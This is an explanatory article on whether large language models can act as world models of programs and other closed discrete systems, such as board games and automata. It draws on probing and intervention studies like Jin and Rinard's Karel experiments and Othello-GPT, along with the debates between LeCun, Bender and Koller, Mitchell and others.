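# Large language models as world models of programs and other closed discrete systems

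## What does it mean for a language model to be a world model of a program?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is source code, and programmers now use these models to write, repair and explain software. Predicting what a program will do is a separate task. In AI research, a world model takes the current state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state. The environment can be a kitchen, a chessboard or a running program. A language model would be a world model of a program if it could take the code and an input and predict, step by step, what happens when a computer runs the program, without running the code itself.

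Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several overlapping but different definitions. One requires internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world, and another requires representations that preserve as much causal structure as a task needs. The definition can be stricter for programs, because each of its terms corresponds exactly to something in a running program.

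### Tokens, states and transitions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. During training, it receives the start of a text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This task, called next-token prediction, suits text partly because the vocabulary is finite, as Yann LeCun points out in a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*). No one can say for certain which word comes next, but a model can spread probability over a finite list of words. Nobody knows how to do the same over all possible next frames of a video.

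Training a model to predict the next token makes no reference to what code does when it runs. If the training text is a program, the target is the next piece of source code. The values of the variables appear only if somebody wrote them in a comment or pasted in the output. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), a survey of models for code, contrasts next-token prediction with predicting possible future states of an environment.

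For a program, the state is the value of every variable together with the place that execution has reached. The action is the statement that the computer executes next, as Rahmani (2026) puts it in *Debugging code world models*. A transition function T then gives the new state:

s' = T(s, a)

The semantics of the programming language, meaning the rules for what each construct does when it runs, fix T completely. Take three lines of Python:

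```python
x = 3
for i in range(3):
    x = x*2 - i
```

The expression `range(3)` supplies the values 0, 1 and 2 in turn, so the indented line runs three times.

| Step executed | x | i | Where execution stands afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x = 3` | 3 | none yet | at the loop header |
| header supplies 0 | 3 | 0 | at the assignment |
| `x = x*2 - i` | 6 | 0 | at the loop header |
| header supplies 1 | 6 | 1 | at the assignment |
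| `x = x*2 - i` | 11 | 1 | at the loop header |
| header supplies 2 | 11 | 2 | at the assignment |
| `x = x*2 - i` | 20 | 2 | at the loop header |
| header has no values left | 20 | 2 | past the loop |

A predictor has to carry the value of x, the value of i and its place in the program from row to row. If it loses any one of these, it can't reliably predict the next row. If it knows that x = 6 and i = 0 but has lost its place, it may apply the assignment a second time and get 12. If it knows its place and that x = 6 but has lost i, the next value could be 12, 11 or 10. (Python also keeps a hidden counter of how far through `range(3)` it has got, but in this program i gives the same information.) The predictor can safely forget earlier values, such as x having been 3, because the current state contains everything about the run so far that can affect the rest of it.

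Calling a statement an "action" is odd in one way, because the code and the current state determine which statement comes next, whereas a robot or its controller can choose among actions. Predicting a run therefore requires both finding the right next statement and applying it correctly, and a mistake in either carries into every row that follows.

### Why programs, board games and automata

The loop is a closed discrete system. Its states are separate and countable, so x is 6 or 11, with nothing in between. The rules are fixed, and anyone can look them up. The same state and action always lead to the same next state. Nothing outside the description affects the loop, whereas many real programs are affected by things like a clock, a network or another user.

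Ankit Maloo (2026), in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, distinguishes closed systems from open ones by comparing chess with poker. Maloo argues that writing code resembles chess because the system is deterministic, the rules are explicit, no hidden state matters, correctness can be checked, and no opponent adapts to the player's moves. Maloo adds that a software engineer's job is much more like poker, since it involves guessing what a client really wants or how other developers will misuse an interface. The run of a program is therefore closed, unlike most of the work around it.

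Closed discrete systems vary widely in size. Finite automata are at the small end. They are machines with finitely many states that move from one to another as they read symbols. An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can read a string of zeros and ones and keep track of whether the number of ones so far is even. Chess and Othello also have finitely many positions, though far too many to list. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, puts finite automata and general-purpose software on a single scale of systems governed by formal specifications, and describes software as approximating a deterministic state machine. That description suits deployed software, but the loop above is exactly a deterministic state machine.

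Researchers like these systems as test beds because they can compute the truth exactly. An interpreter gives the correct next state for any program, and a game engine does the same for any position, so researchers can generate as many new test cases with correct answers as they need. They can also read the system's hidden state as easily as its visible output. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) finds the clearest evidence about world models in language models in domains like these, where the underlying state is objectively defined and can be recovered from the text alone. Lyu, Huang and colleagues chose code for the same reason in *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code*.

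LeCun uses the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that the pen will fall, but not in which direction, so a wrong guess about the direction is little evidence of how good the predictor is. But if a predictor gives 12 where the loop gives 11, noise can't explain the error.

### Holding the state, giving the answer, writing the steps

People who say that a language model "has a world model" of programs may mean that its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text, hold the program state. They may instead mean that the model's answers match what programs do, or that it can write out a program's states one by one. Arguments often switch between these claims, but evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

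Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out criteria for the claim that a network's activations contain a world model. They split the network at some layer. The earlier part, f₁, turns the input text into activations, and the later part, f₂, turns the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, such as a linear one, recovers a feature of the world from them. For the loop, g applied to f₁(text) should give the value of x at a chosen moment. In practice g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations.

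The probe must be simple because a powerful one could work out the state by itself from activations that merely store a compressed copy of the input, as Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. With the loop, such a probe would in effect be running the program, and the experimenter would credit the language model with what the probe computed.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial successes. The world model must be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function could read the same feature straight from the input. Finding a 3 in the activations would prove little, since 3 appears in the source code. Finding 11, which doesn't appear there, would be more interesting. The world model must also be "emergent", meaning that the feature can't simply be read off the output the task requires. If the task is to state the final x, finding 20 in the activations just before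 the answer would be unsurprising.

A network might encode x in some of its activations but compute its answer from others. To test whether it uses the encoded value, researchers change the activations that encode it and check whether the output changes as predicted. If they replace the code for 11 with the code for 12 after the second pass, a model that relies on that value should end with 12·2 − 2 = 22 instead of 20. Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the sentiment of the review. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one.

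Passing all of these tests would not be enough for a model to meet the definition s' = T(s, a), because Li and colleagues deliberately restrict their criteria to the representation of states and leave the effects of actions to future work. A network could encode x = 11 correctly and still have no general method for getting from 11 to 20.

The claim about answers needs different evidence from the claim about activations, and good answers do not establish anything about activations. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table, and they say it would be unhelpful to describe this program as having a model of the game. The loop's final value can also be predicted without following each step. After n passes, x equals 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 1, which for n = 3 gives 16 + 4 = 20. A predictor using that formula would get every final value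 right without representing the intermediate values 6 and 11, but the formula would not work for a loop with a different body.

So the test has to use programs and inputs that the model can't have memorised, and it should include changes to familiar ones. For example, the result is 28 if x starts at 4, and 37 with `range(4)` and the original start. Mitchell describes a scale by MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that sorts models by the questions they can answer. A lookup table can answer only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system also shows which planet is nearest the Sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be relative to one another later. Only a simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. "What if x had started at 4?" is also a question for a simulator. There is no limit to the number of such questions, so any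 finite test covers only a sample of them.

Written-out states are the easiest of the three to check. We can compare the model's text row by row with a real execution trace, which records each executed line and the state after it. A wrong row is an error even if the final answer is correct. Rahmani shows output from models trained on traces, in which each executed statement appears with a snapshot of the variables and two dots stand for any value that has not changed.

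Writing out the trace also makes the task easier. Once "x = 11, i = 1" is on the page, the model can read it back, so each new row requires only one application of T. A model may therefore write a flawless trace but be unable to track the same state from source code to answer without writing it down. It can also give a correct final answer after a faulty trace, if it reached the answer another way. Changing a written 11 to 12 and checking whether the model then produces 22 would show whether it relies on the rows it writes.

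### Usable and exact

An exact world model of a programming language would give the right next state for every state and every statement the language allows. A usable one is right often enough for some purpose. Li and colleagues define the exact case with equations, but they expect real networks to satisfy these only approximately, and they say that what counts as a good approximation depends on context. They cite an investigation that inferred a world model from probes that were far from perfect but did significantly better than chance. Such results are reasonable evidence that a network does more than memorise surface statistics, though it could still be combining a partial world model with assorted rules of thumb.

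Predicting x better than chance is not enough for someone who needs its correct value. Errors also accumulate over a run. If a predictor gets each step right with probability 0.99, its errors are independent, and a wrong state never corrects itself, it will be right about 97% of the time over three steps and about 37% over a hundred. Its usefulness therefore depends as much on the length of the run as on its accuracy at each step.

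A world model can be exact without being complete. Gary Marcus writes in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that world models always leave out some details and don't need to be complete to be useful, but they do need to be trustworthy. A predictor of the loop can ignore where in memory the computer stores x, as long as it predicts the 11 exactly.

### What the disagreement is about

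LeCun, the best-known critic of language models as a route to general intelligence, uses the definition of a world model given above, in which the model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In a 2026 interview, *AI for the Real World*, he makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he says language models work because "the mere manipulation of symbols is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning." In the same interview, he calls them "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions.

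The two statements are compatible if the denial is read as a claim about physics. They seem to clash because executing `x = x*2 - i` is an action and 11 is its consequence, so a model that gives 11 has predicted a consequence in LeCun's sense. His other statements are narrower. In an April lecture he said that "almost none" of today's agentic systems, those that act in the world, can predict the outcome of what they do (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). In October he said in Seoul that language models lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world (Jo, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (2026)). *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) also reports that his complaint was about reliability.

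The exception is a smaller concession than it seems. LeCun also points out that when a model's outputs are programs or proofs, a computer can run and check them, which lets developers score outputs automatically during training. That could make a model very good at writing programs without making it good at predicting what they do. Yet his main reasons for doubting language models barely apply to predicting what a program does. One is that the physical world is full of detail that no system can predict, but the loop has no such detail. Another is that a pure language model does not search among possible futures, as a planner must, but a deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible future.

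Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, rejects the opposition between language models and world models altogether. A world model, in this opinion paper, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a distribution over starting states. A language model fits the scheme as a restricted special case. The state is the sequence of tokens so far, the only action is to choose one more token, and the transition appends that token to the sequence. Dubois lists the restrictions:

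- states are always discrete token sequences
- each step adds a single token
- the model recomputes its internal state from the context at every pass instead of storing it
- training uses raw text instead of records of states, actions and next states
- the architecture is a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, which developed together with token prediction

The containment holds, but only by definition, and its "state" is the text so far, not the state of the program. If the text is the three-line loop followed by "the final value of x is", then appending "20" and appending "19" are both valid transitions in Dubois's scheme. The transition function can't be wrong, because it only appends the chosen token. Only the choice of token, which Dubois calls the policy, can be right or wrong. A physicist's blog post, *LLMs are world models*, reaches a similar conclusion.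 It treats written language as a world in its own right, so the question becomes which world a model models. For code, the candidates are the world of source text and the world of runs, and a model can be accurate about one but not the other.

Dubois also points to evidence that networks trained only on the moves of a board game encode the whole board in their activations. LeCun's objection that language models predict "tokens, not states" therefore, Dubois argues, confuses a model's inputs and outputs with its internal representation. This is the claim about activations, and it depends on the probing experiments. Dubois agrees with LeCun that current language models cannot plan with a world model that operates on abstract states and responds to actions, but sees a gradual path towards models that can. The hardest part is getting enough data. Dubois estimates that there are about 10⁹ records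 that pair observations with actions, compared with about 10¹³ tokens of text. For programs, an interpreter can generate as many such records as needed, and Meta's Code World Model, which Copet and colleagues (2025) present in *CWM*, trains on them.

Others think that language models only imitate surface patterns. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a central question in the field is still whether language models are "stochastic parrots", a term Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, or have emergent world models. Mitchell reports a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model that learns only from text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. She also gives an example of what the sceptics have in mind. A network classified photographs of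 skin lesions well, but its developers noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. In the training photographs, rulers and malignant lesions tended to appear together.

A programmer's essay, *LLMs aren't world models* (2025), questions whether language models have world models of closed systems. It describes a chess game in which the programmer deliberately played weak moves to avoid openings the language model had seen many times. Around move 10, the model tried to move a knight that was not on the board. The essay also predicted that language models would never handle large code bases autonomously, because that would require a model of the program. Coding agents have since done so, but their success doesn't show whether language models can model programs, because an agent can run the code and read the result instead of predicting it.

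The essay's better argument is that training puts little pressure on a model to learn where the chess pieces stand, because knowing this would help only marginally in predicting the text of chess games and commentary. Similarly, much source code can be predicted without knowing the values of its variables. After `x = x*2 -`, for example, the next token is `i` whatever the value of x. But some text about programs depends on what happens when they run. A tutorial may print the output under the code, and a test may assert that the result equals 20. In these cases, a model that could work out the value would predict the next token better than one that could not.

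## Can a model learn what programs do from their text alone?

The best-known argument about learning from code is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a model trained only on the form of a language has no way to learn its meaning. The paper is mostly about human language, but it also applies the argument to Java, where "meaning" is much easier to define. The argument assumes training data without tutorials and tests, which show a model some of what programs do.

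### The Java argument

Form is anything observable about a piece of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a source file. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. For Java, that something is a program's behaviour. A program e, once compiled and run, acts as a function i from inputs to outputs, and the meaning of Java is the set of all such pairs (e, i).

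Bender and Koller imagine training a language model, of any kind and for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model gets only the code, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. It is then asked to execute a program and give the output. They agree that this test is "ridiculous", and say that this is their point. Anyone who has learned what Java means can execute it, but the training data doesn't include what a learner would need to work out that meaning.

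The argument has four premises:

- A system that has learned the meaning of a programming language can execute programs in it.
- The training data is form alone, without inputs or outputs.
- Form alone contains no information about how to execute a program.
- More form, or a better learner, does not change this.

The third premise is strongest in an extreme case. Suppose two versions of Java differ in what some construct does, but programmers happen to write exactly the same files in both. No learner could tell from the files which version they were written in. So text can teach semantics only to the extent that different semantics would lead people to write different text.

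Real training data breaks the second premise because some of the text depends on what programs do. The line `assert total([2, 3]) == 5` would end in 6 if `total` multiplied the numbers instead of adding them. The output printed under a tutorial's code would also change if the code did something different, as would documentation that describes what a function returns. Bender and Koller discuss unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check a program against expected results. They accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They think such a learner has more than form to work with.

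Whether assertions contain enough information to learn what programs do is a mathematical question, but it takes experiments to find out whether a model can use them without special equipment.

### What assertions can settle

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, took up the mathematical question. Instead of the patchy supply of tests in real code, they give the learner an oracle. The learner submits two expressions, e and e′, and some surrounding code κ, called the context. The oracle replies whether the two expressions have the same value there:

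ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

The learner succeeds if it can "emulate" the language. With the oracle's help, it computes a representation μ(e) of each expression e. A separate procedure δ, with no access to the oracle, then takes two representations and a context, and must always decide correctly whether the expressions are equal in that context. The same μ and δ must work for every language in the class under study, because the learner isn't told in advance which language it will be given.

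Whether a model can learn what programs do from their text alone depends on a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Simple arithmetic qualifies, since `2+6` is 8 wherever it appears. Python is not strongly transparent, because the value of a variable depends on the code that ran before it. In `x = 2; x + 6`, `x` is 2, but in the loop from the previous section it was 3, 6, 11 and 20 at different moments.

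A short procedure proves that strongly transparent languages can always be emulated. Given an expression e, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as e. It returns the position of the first match. For both `2+6` and `4+4` the first match is `8`, so they get the same number. The search always ends because e itself is on the list. Two expressions are equal exactly when their numbers match, and transparency guarantees that this holds in every context.

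This is a loose definition of learning, because the procedure queries the oracle for each new expression and never learns how to add. A trained language model has no oracle to query when it is given a new program.

For languages that are not strongly transparent, Merrill and colleagues construct a case where even the oracle isn't enough:

```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Here `n` stands for a number written out in the program, such as 10. `M` is a constant set by the rules of the language, and its value never appears in the text. It could be any whole number or infinity. The learner has to determine when `leq()` equals `True`. Suppose it asks about n = 10, 100 and 1000, and the oracle answers each time that the two are equal. These answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 1001, which would make the expressions unequal from n = 1001 onward. Whenever the learner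 stops asking, some finite M larger than every n it has tried will also fit the answers. The learner would build identical representations for the language with that M and the language with infinite M, so δ must be wrong about one of them.

Emulation can still be possible without strong transparency. If the learner knows M, the difficulty disappears. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M with few questions by repeatedly halving the range. The definition also allows no errors. Merrill and colleagues take their result to strengthen Bender and Koller's case, and it does rule out a general guarantee that assertions are enough for perfect understanding. But it doesn't prevent a model from learning Python well, since Python is not an unknown language drawn from an infinite family, and much of the text about Python states its rules.

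### Training on nothing but assertions

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, replaced the oracle with ordinary training text. Their language consists of logical expressions built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". Each line of the corpus is a true equation between two compound expressions, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F). Neither side is ever a bare T or F, so no line directly states an expression's value.

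Wu and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next token of these lines. They then trained a probe to judge from the network's activations whether two unseen expressions were equal. The probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with about 50% with an untrained network. In a test without a probe, the model gave the right truth value for a blank a higher probability than the wrong one 97% of the time on average. Bender and Koller had given GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", received answers such as seven, six and ten, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Wu and colleagues offer their result as a reply, at least for strongly transparent languages.

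The result depended on the kind of equations in the corpus. Without lines of the form a=a, the probe did no better than chance. With them it reached 92.7%, and adding the reverse of every equation (b=a for each a=b) raised it to 98.8%. Programmers have little reason to write `assert x == x`, so real code is unlikely to contain such direct evidence. Wu and colleagues also made the language context-dependent by letting some negations flip the value of T or F elsewhere in the expression. The same probe fell to 79.9%, so context made the meanings harder to learn, though the model still learned a good deal about them.

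What a model can learn about meaning from text also depends on how people write. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a theory of how to use a model's probabilities for English sentences to tell whether one entails another. The theory assumed that writers avoid redundancy. A test based on it distinguished entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, because the theory had not properly accounted for how redundant human writing is. Learning from assertions similarly relies on programmers mostly writing tests that pass.

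### A robot on a grid

Logical expressions have values but no changing state. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses programs whose state changes as they run. They are written in a simplified version of Karel, a language that Stanford University developed in the 1970s to teach programming. Each program controls a robot on an 8 by 8 grid containing obstacles and markers, using five operations: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. If an obstacle is in the way, `move` does nothing. There are no loops, conditions or variables, so each operation leads to exactly one next state.

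Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. They ran each one on five random starting grids and recorded the final grids. Each training example is a text containing the five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by the program. The pairs only partially specify the program, since other programs could produce the same results on those five grids. The text leaves out the states in between. If the robot starts facing north and the program is `turnRight; move; move`, the text includes its final position two squares further east, but not its position after the first move.

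They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict the next token of these examples. Information about the intermediate states would improve its predictions. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position and facing it, `move` is a good guess for the next operation.

In each test, the model received five new pairs of starting and final grids and wrote a program, which counted as correct if it turned every starting grid into the right final grid. For the first half of training, the model produced repetitive programs and got about 10% right. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, accuracy rose to 92.4%. By then the model's programs were on average shorter than those that had generated the examples, so it was not just reproducing the kind of program it had seen.

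At regular intervals during training, Jin and Rinard saved the model's activations as it generated programs one operation at a time. They executed each unfinished program to get the robot's true state, then trained probes to predict three features of that state from the activations: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

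Early scores were erratic and sometimes high because the model's programs could be trivial to predict. At one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` operations whatever grids it received, so the robot never moved and a probe could easily predict its state. Scores were lowest when the programs became varied, and then rose steadily. By the end, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%.

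Over the second half of training, the probe scores rose almost linearly with the share of correct programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This fits the idea that the model writes better programs because it tracks the robot, but doesn't establish it. The correlation comes from about ten snapshots of a single training run, and any two abilities that improve steadily over the same period will correlate.

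### Changing what the operations mean

A more serious objection is that the probe itself might be running the program. The activations might contain only the starting grids and the operations so far. Because Jin and Rinard trained the probe on the true intermediate states, it could have learned to apply those operations to the grids.

Their control works as follows:

1. Keep the trained model, the programs it wrote and its saved activations exactly as they are.
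2. Give the operations new meanings. In the "flip" version, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` swap. In the "adversarial" version all five change: `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right.
3. Execute the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, which gives a new set of states.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old activations.
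5. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

With the robot facing north, `turnRight; move` normally leaves it one square to the east, facing east. Under the adversarial meanings, it ends one square to the north, facing west. If the activations hold only the list of operations, a new probe can learn the adversarial meanings as easily as the normal ones, and its score should barely change. If they instead hold "one square east, facing east", the new probe has to work out the adversarial state from the normal one, and some of the information it needs may be missing. For example, adding `putMarker` to the program doesn't change the robot's normal position or direction, but under the adversarial meanings it turns the robot to face south.

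The scores for the current state at the end of training were:

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the altered meanings. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a list of operations, and that the model itself represents part of the semantics. But the drops were much smaller than the scores. A probe with two hidden layers reached 76.1% on states unrelated to the model's training, so a high probe score alone is weak evidence about what the model represents.

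It is also hard to know how big the gaps should be. The flip states are close to a mirror image of the true ones, so a probe could easily get them from the true state, and a small gap is expected even if the model tracks the robot perfectly. In the adversarial version, four of the five operations turn the robot, compared with two of five in the original. Its states are therefore probably harder to work out from a list, which may account for some of the drop.

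Jin and Rinard (2024) acknowledge in a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, that the controls in the 2023 version of their experiment did not meet the conditions for a valid baseline, which require, roughly, that the altered language be no harder for a probe than the real one. Their new control changes only the meanings of the three movement operations, so that `turnRight` turns left, `turnLeft` moves and `move` turns right. All three are equally common in the random training programs, so neither language is harder to learn.

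The follow-up also hid the answers by replacing each final grid in the model's input with a copy of the starting grid. This makes the experiment closer to Bender and Koller's test, because the model gets a program and an input but not the result. Jin and Rinard had earlier tried blanking out the final grids, but the result was inconclusive because the gap between the original and flip scores fell below one point. With the new control, for states six to ten operations into a program, the gap was about 12 points for a probe with one hidden layer and 15 for a probe with two. At other depths, the gaps were about 4 and 7 points.

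This difference matters because the training programs had six to ten operations, so the model had seen final grids at those depths but never a grid labelled as the result of, say, three operations. It might have been recalling states instead of working them out. The larger gap at familiar depths suggests some recall, but recall can't easily explain why the gap is still positive at unfamiliar depths. In the original experiment, accuracy for the robot's position also fell from 93% after one operation to 63% after eight (with two hidden layers), as one would expect if small errors accumulate during execution.

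### How far the result reaches

The experiment counts against Bender and Koller's claim that a learner needs special equipment to use examples of inputs and outputs. The network learned part of the semantics from next-token prediction alone, though nobody told it which grids were inputs or that the operations did anything to them. The experiment doesn't refute the Java argument as Bender and Koller state it, because every program in the corpus comes with five inputs and outputs.

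The results support only a claim of partial learning, since even the best probe was wrong about the robot fairly often, and the probes covered only three features of the state. The language is also easy. It has no variables, so it avoids the feature of Python that breaks strong transparency, and it has no loops or conditions, so the next operation never depends on the state.

Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the operations but not the model's activations, so they did not test whether the model relies on the robot's position when it chooses an operation. A probe can't settle that, as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*. Researchers have run such tests on models of board games by changing the models' activations.

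The result also doesn't show how much a model learns from ordinary code, where most programs come without any worked examples. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes a method for generating synthetic training data for code models, treats such code as only a sparse signal about semantics, so it adds records of executed programs to the training text. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) questions whether models that seem to have learned a language's rules would follow different rules if given them.

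## Do models keep track of state internally, and do they use it?

The best-known test of whether a network uses the state that probes can read from its activations involves the board game Othello.

### A network trained on lists of moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on what the squares around it hold, and one move can change discs several squares away.

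Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as E3 followed by D3. The training data contained no explicit information about a board, two players or colours, and the tokens did not indicate which squares were neighbours. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained on human championship games made illegal top predictions 5.17% of the time.

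Memorisation can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another version of the model without the quarter of possible games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the network's best layer. The same probes were wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network.

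To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. Suppose Black opens with E3, which leaves this position (B for black, W for white):

```
     2  3  4  5  6
D    .  .  B  W  .
E    .  B  B  B  .
F    .  .  .  .  .
```

White can reply at D3, F3 or F5. If the disc on D4 were white, D3 would be illegal, but F2, F4 and F6 would become legal. An intervention adjusts the activations until the probe decodes a white disc on D4, without changing the input list of moves. If the network uses the encoded board, it should drop D3 from its predictions and add the three new moves.

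Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play. For a changed board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention, because they still fitted the original board, and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

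Li and colleagues got the best results by changing the activations in several successive layers. When they changed only one layer, later layers could partly undo the change because they still received unedited information about the earlier moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that these results did not impress her at first, since a probe with a hidden layer might have worked out the board itself. The poor score on the untrained network and the interventions are some evidence against this, but the failure of the linear probes still needed explaining.

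Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained on the wrong categories, black and white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so the same rules for legal moves apply at every turn if it codes discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours". The code for a black disc then switches every turn, even if the disc isn't flipped. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to combine the code with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

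With the new categories, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75% for black and white. Interventions also became simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

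Mitchell changed her mind about Othello-GPT after she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove this result. In 2025, researchers repeated the board-reading part of the work with seven language models of various designs, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features, so the encoding doesn't depend on one small network's design.

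### One update rule or many local ones

A network could arrive at a correct board in more than one way. Someone who knows Othello applies the same rule wherever they place a disc. They follow each of the eight lines out from it and flip the opposing discs up to the next disc of their own colour. Mitchell discusses a 2024 analysis by student researchers, who concluded that Othello-GPT instead combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. This is often called the "bag of heuristics" reading.

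One neuron, for example, responds when somebody has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is right if the move has just captured B4 and C4. But the neuron responds regardless of whose discs were there. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved, the move captures nothing along that line, and C4 may still belong to the other player. Other neurons then have to outweigh this one's effect. Mitchell compares such a system to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles.

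Good predictions on ordinary boards can't settle which reading is right, because enough local rules could cover every line on the board. The success on unreachable boards rules out a lookup table of whole positions, but not local rules such as a table of line patterns. The legality of a move depends on only a few lines, and each line may look familiar even when the board as a whole is unreachable.

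Damaging the network would give better evidence. If separate neurons handle separate patterns, removing a few should harm only the moves that depend on their patterns, whereas damage to a single mechanism reused everywhere should affect moves all over the board. Mitchell also suggests testing the network on a 10 by 10 board, to which a general rule should carry over easily. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so the test would measure how much further training it needs.

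Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried the damage test in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. To find rule-like neurons, they first fitted every neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the squares and the last move. Trees at most four questions deep described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well (R² above 0.7). When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

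For each square, they then chose two line patterns that could make a move there legal. They switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern and compared two groups of positions. In the first, the move was legal because of that pattern. In the second, it was legal because of the other one. They found the clearest difference in the 48 squares outside the middle of the board:

| Effect on the legal move's probability | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
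|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The damage was mostly local, as we would expect if the network relies on heuristics. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even after the neurons for its pattern were removed, so the network must have other ways to find it. More than half the neurons in the layer had no good short description, and some of these may follow rules too long for a four-question tree. Singh and colleagues also point to work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership across several moves and don't follow local rules at all.

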